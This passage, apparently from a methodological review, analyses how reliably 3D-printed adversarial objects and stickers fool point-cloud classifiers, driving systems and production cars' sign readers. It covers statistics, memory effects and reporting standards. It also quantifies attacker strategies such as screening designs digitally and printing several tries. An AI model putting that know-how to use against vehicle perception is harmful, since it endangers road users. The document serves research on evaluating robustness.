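A design can also pass the digital test by luck, because each test uses a new set of points. If every Mesh Attack design fooled PointNet on 90% of these sets, an average of 13.5 out of 15 designs that had passed once would pass a second test, even without being printed. A result of 12 after printing would be only 1.5 below that average, which leaves little loss to attribute to printing.

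GeoA3's results must have a different pattern. If each of its designs succeeded on 20% of draws, only about 3 of the 15 should have worked on a fresh scan, yet 11 did. Probably a minority of its designs work reliably and the rest rarely work.

ε-ISO's printed rates need no such multiplication, because Miao and colleagues did not limit their random sample to designs that had worked on a computer.

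Researchers can also select the conditions of a test, as Cao and colleagues did when they chose the positions for their small cones.

### Fifteen prints and two thousand frames

With few prints, chance alone can move the success rate a long way. A 95% Wilson interval shows how far. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes in $n$ trials, the interval contains every true rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

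| Printed test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour attack | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| GeoA3 | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| Mesh Attack | 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% |

The intervals for GeoA3 and Mesh Attack overlap almost completely, so the printed tests alone can't show which attack survives printing better. If the true rates were 73% and 80%, a study would need about 630 prints for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

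The start-to-finish rates differ, almost entirely because of the digital test. Multiplying each interval by the digital pass rate gives about 9% to 18% for GeoA3 and 49% to 84% for Mesh Attack. This calculation treats the pass rates as exact, which is reasonable because they come from a test set of 2,468 objects, most of which the classifier recognised.

Taking more pictures of the same object helps much less than printing more objects. For each classifier and background, the TT3D experiment has 2,000 frames, 200 for each of ten objects. How much these frames are worth depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between objects:

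$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{2000}{1 + 199\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 96 independent trials. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 20, and if every object either always or never fools the classifier, to ten. Huang and colleagues give no results for individual objects, so readers can't estimate $\rho$.

Shrestha and colleagues handle this problem better by resampling whole vehicles instead of views when they calculate their simulated intervals. With only three test vehicles, one resample in nine consists of the same vehicle three times, so an interval can exclude zero only if the decal has an effect on each vehicle separately.

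Grouping the data correctly does not make a very small sample reliable. In the printed test, the 95% interval for the fall in RetinaNet's confidence was 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero, even though almost all of the fall came from a single camera position.

The optimisation adds further randomness because each run can produce a different design. In a single run, measured inks beat screen colours on all six ordinary segmentation models, but after three runs of each, the advantage held on only three of the models. A study that prints the result of a single run, as with one cone or one turtle, can't show how much the outcome depends on that run.

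### Prints that fail before the test

Wen et al., Zhang et al. and Miao et al. report how many objects they printed, but their descriptions of the printed tests do not mention how many prints failed or needed a second attempt. Goel et al. at least mention the plugs they had to repair before slicing.

The effect of leaving out failed prints depends on why they failed. If a print comes loose from the bed by accident, the maker can print it again, and the failure wastes only time and plastic. Suppose a quarter of prints failed this way, as in the first round of Du and colleagues' study of ordinary printing. Mesh Attack's estimate of 72% would fall to 54% for an attacker with one attempt, but would hardly change for one who could reprint.

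Leaving out prints that failed because of their shape would remove the designs with the thinnest walls or steepest overhangs, so the success rate would cover only designs that were easy to make. Researchers who replace a failed design with an easier one create the same bias without changing the number of prints they report.

### From white-box tests to production cars

Several features of these experiments favour the attacker. Most of the attacks on scanned objects and driving systems used the target model's gradients. Without them, success can fall sharply even before printing, as it did when Miao and colleagues tested designs made to fool PointNet on other networks. The scanner tests also used dense scans of isolated objects, whereas a LiDAR on a moving car produces sparse, cluttered data.

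Most of the experiments test one network or an open-source system, while a commercial product adds tracking, memory and rules. This is a more serious problem for the results than the age of the target models. PointNet and InceptionV3 are about ten years old, but Tex3D disrupted a vision-language-action (VLA) model in 2026.

Researchers have tried printed attacks on production cars, using flat signs and stickers instead of 3D objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed signs consistently misled a car's sign reader in real driving.

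In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold across different cars. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024 without access to their software. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, computed each one using two public detectors, and printed them as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs.

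Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both. With six stickers for each sign, these five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph in bright sunlight. The cars read the unaltered signs on every drive.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked on all three drives, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models not used to create the attacks. The recreated attacks succeeded in 60.5% to 98.7% of cases on the public detectors, close to or above the original figures, so poor copies do not explain the gap.

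The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. The attack with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled one car's stop-sign recognition on every drive when it was computed using Faster R-CNN, but never when it was computed using YOLOv5.

A single result of 0 out of 3 drives rules out very little, because a sticker that hid the sign on 63% of drives would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time. Treating the 30 combinations as independent gives an interval of about 2% to 21% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same cars and attacks appear many times.

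The two averages also measure different things, because the original papers counted frames or short stretches of distance, while Wang and colleagues counted drives. Wang and colleagues also showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still displayed or cleared the sign as if it were there, showing that they keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

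If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack works with probability $p$ at each of $k$ independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole drive with probability $p^k$. With a 90% success rate at each of 20 moments, this probability is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once.

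Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks on this basis. Some that had scored roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. None of the six stop-sign stickers fooled the one car without memory, and the only car that any sticker fooled had it. The cars' networks probably also differ too much from the public detectors for most of the attacks to transfer.

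The results do not translate directly to 3D objects, because a car may track a cone or another vehicle differently from a sign. But they show that a success rate per frame or position can fail to predict whether a car will react to an object. Apollo missed the small adversarial cone at 18 of 20 test positions, but a car that passed through all 20 would still have reacted to it if the driving system acted on any single detection.

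### An attacker who can try again

An experiment measures how often a typical design works, but an attacker may need only one that does. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The attacker can also run the resampled-mesh test before printing and discard every design that fails. The table compares the two approaches using the PointNet results.

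| Attack | Digital test before printing | One print | Three prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | No | 14% | 37% |
| Mesh Attack | No | 72% | 98% |
| GeoA3 | Yes | 73% | 98% |
| Mesh Attack | Yes | 80% | 99% |

The digital test removes most of the difference between the attacks. An attacker using GeoA3 would compute about five designs for each one that passed, compared with slightly more than one for Mesh Attack, but the extra designs would take only computing time, not plastic. Even if the true rate for GeoA3's screened designs were 48%, the lower end of its interval, three prints would give an 86% chance of at least one success.

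This applies only to an attacker who can choose freely among objects and target labels. An attacker who needs a particular object to receive a particular label may have no suitable design that passes. The attacker also needs access to the target system, or a close copy of it, to find out which print works.

The tries may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product's software is immune to everything the method produces. If three prints would otherwise have a 98% chance of at least one success, that chance would fall to 49%, and printing a hundred would raise it to no more than 50%.

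In the car tests, each combination of sticker, car and sign either always worked or never did, so repeating the same sticker never changed the result. Trying different stickers helped with one car, because two of the six fooled its stop-sign reader. An attacker with all six stickers could have fooled one of the five pairs of car and sign, or 20%, compared with 6.67% for a sticker chosen at random.

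A low success rate can also come from a weak attack on a vulnerable model. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T with full access to it, their first decal succeeded in only 0.5% of simulated views, about the same as an ordinary design. The optimisation had failed to converge, but the result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was robust. After they corrected the optimisation, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

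An attacker may not need a printer, as Li and colleagues showed with ready-made objects. In one of their simulated scenes, six detectors found 81% to 91% of pedestrians who appeared alone, but only 21% to 38% of those combined with other objects. The difficulty of printing a shape limits one way of making an adversarial object, but has little bearing on attacks that use ready-made ones.

### What a printing study should report

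A useful report would account for every design from computation to the final test. For example, researchers might compute 200 designs, of which 150 pass the resampled-mesh test. They might then print random samples of the designs that passed and those that failed, allowing two attempts per object.

| Stage | Passed the digital test | Failed the digital test |
|---|---|---|
| Designs computed | 150 | 50 |
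| Chosen at random for printing | 60 | 20 |
| Printed and scanned successfully | 57 | 18 |
| Fooled the model | 45 | 2 |

The researchers could report a success rate of 79%, because 45 of the 57 completed prints from the first group worked. Counting the three failed prints lowers this to 75%. Including the designs that failed the digital test, in proportion to their number, gives $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.10$, or about 59%. All three figures are correct, but only the last is the chance that a new design will work. Printing some of the digital failures also lets the researchers measure how often they work instead of assuming that they never do.

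Researchers should choose the number of prints based on the precision they want. If the true rate is about 75%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 72 objects. A comparison of two methods on the same objects, like the one by Miao and colleagues, depends on the objects for which only one method worked. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each object, which also lets readers calculate their own intervals.

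Each adversarial print should ideally be compared with both an unaltered copy and a control that has an ordinary change of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the control's success rate from the attack's, which left a difference of only 0.4 percentage points for the detector FCOS in one simulated run. They leave the rate undefined when the model never detects the unaltered vehicle, because an attack can't hide a vehicle the model already misses.

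Researchers need to define success explicitly. Wen and colleagues, for example, report that 11 prints could still attack PointNet, but don't say whether each print had to be classified as the attacker's chosen label or whether any wrong label counted. Researchers should also state in advance which distances and angles they will test, and report the results for each.

To make the prints reproducible, a paper should report the printer, material, layer height, orientation, slicer and any mesh repairs, and publish the files. It should also compare a scan of each print with the original mesh. Cheng and colleagues provide open-source code for their LiDAR tests, but their protocol does not cover printing.

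A report should also include faults in the experiment. Shrestha and colleagues disclose that they reassembled the reference-marker frame for their photographs incorrectly, so its width was 0.55 times its height when the two should have been equal. They instead used the known length of the toy vehicles to estimate the camera's distance. They also account for the photographs they excluded.
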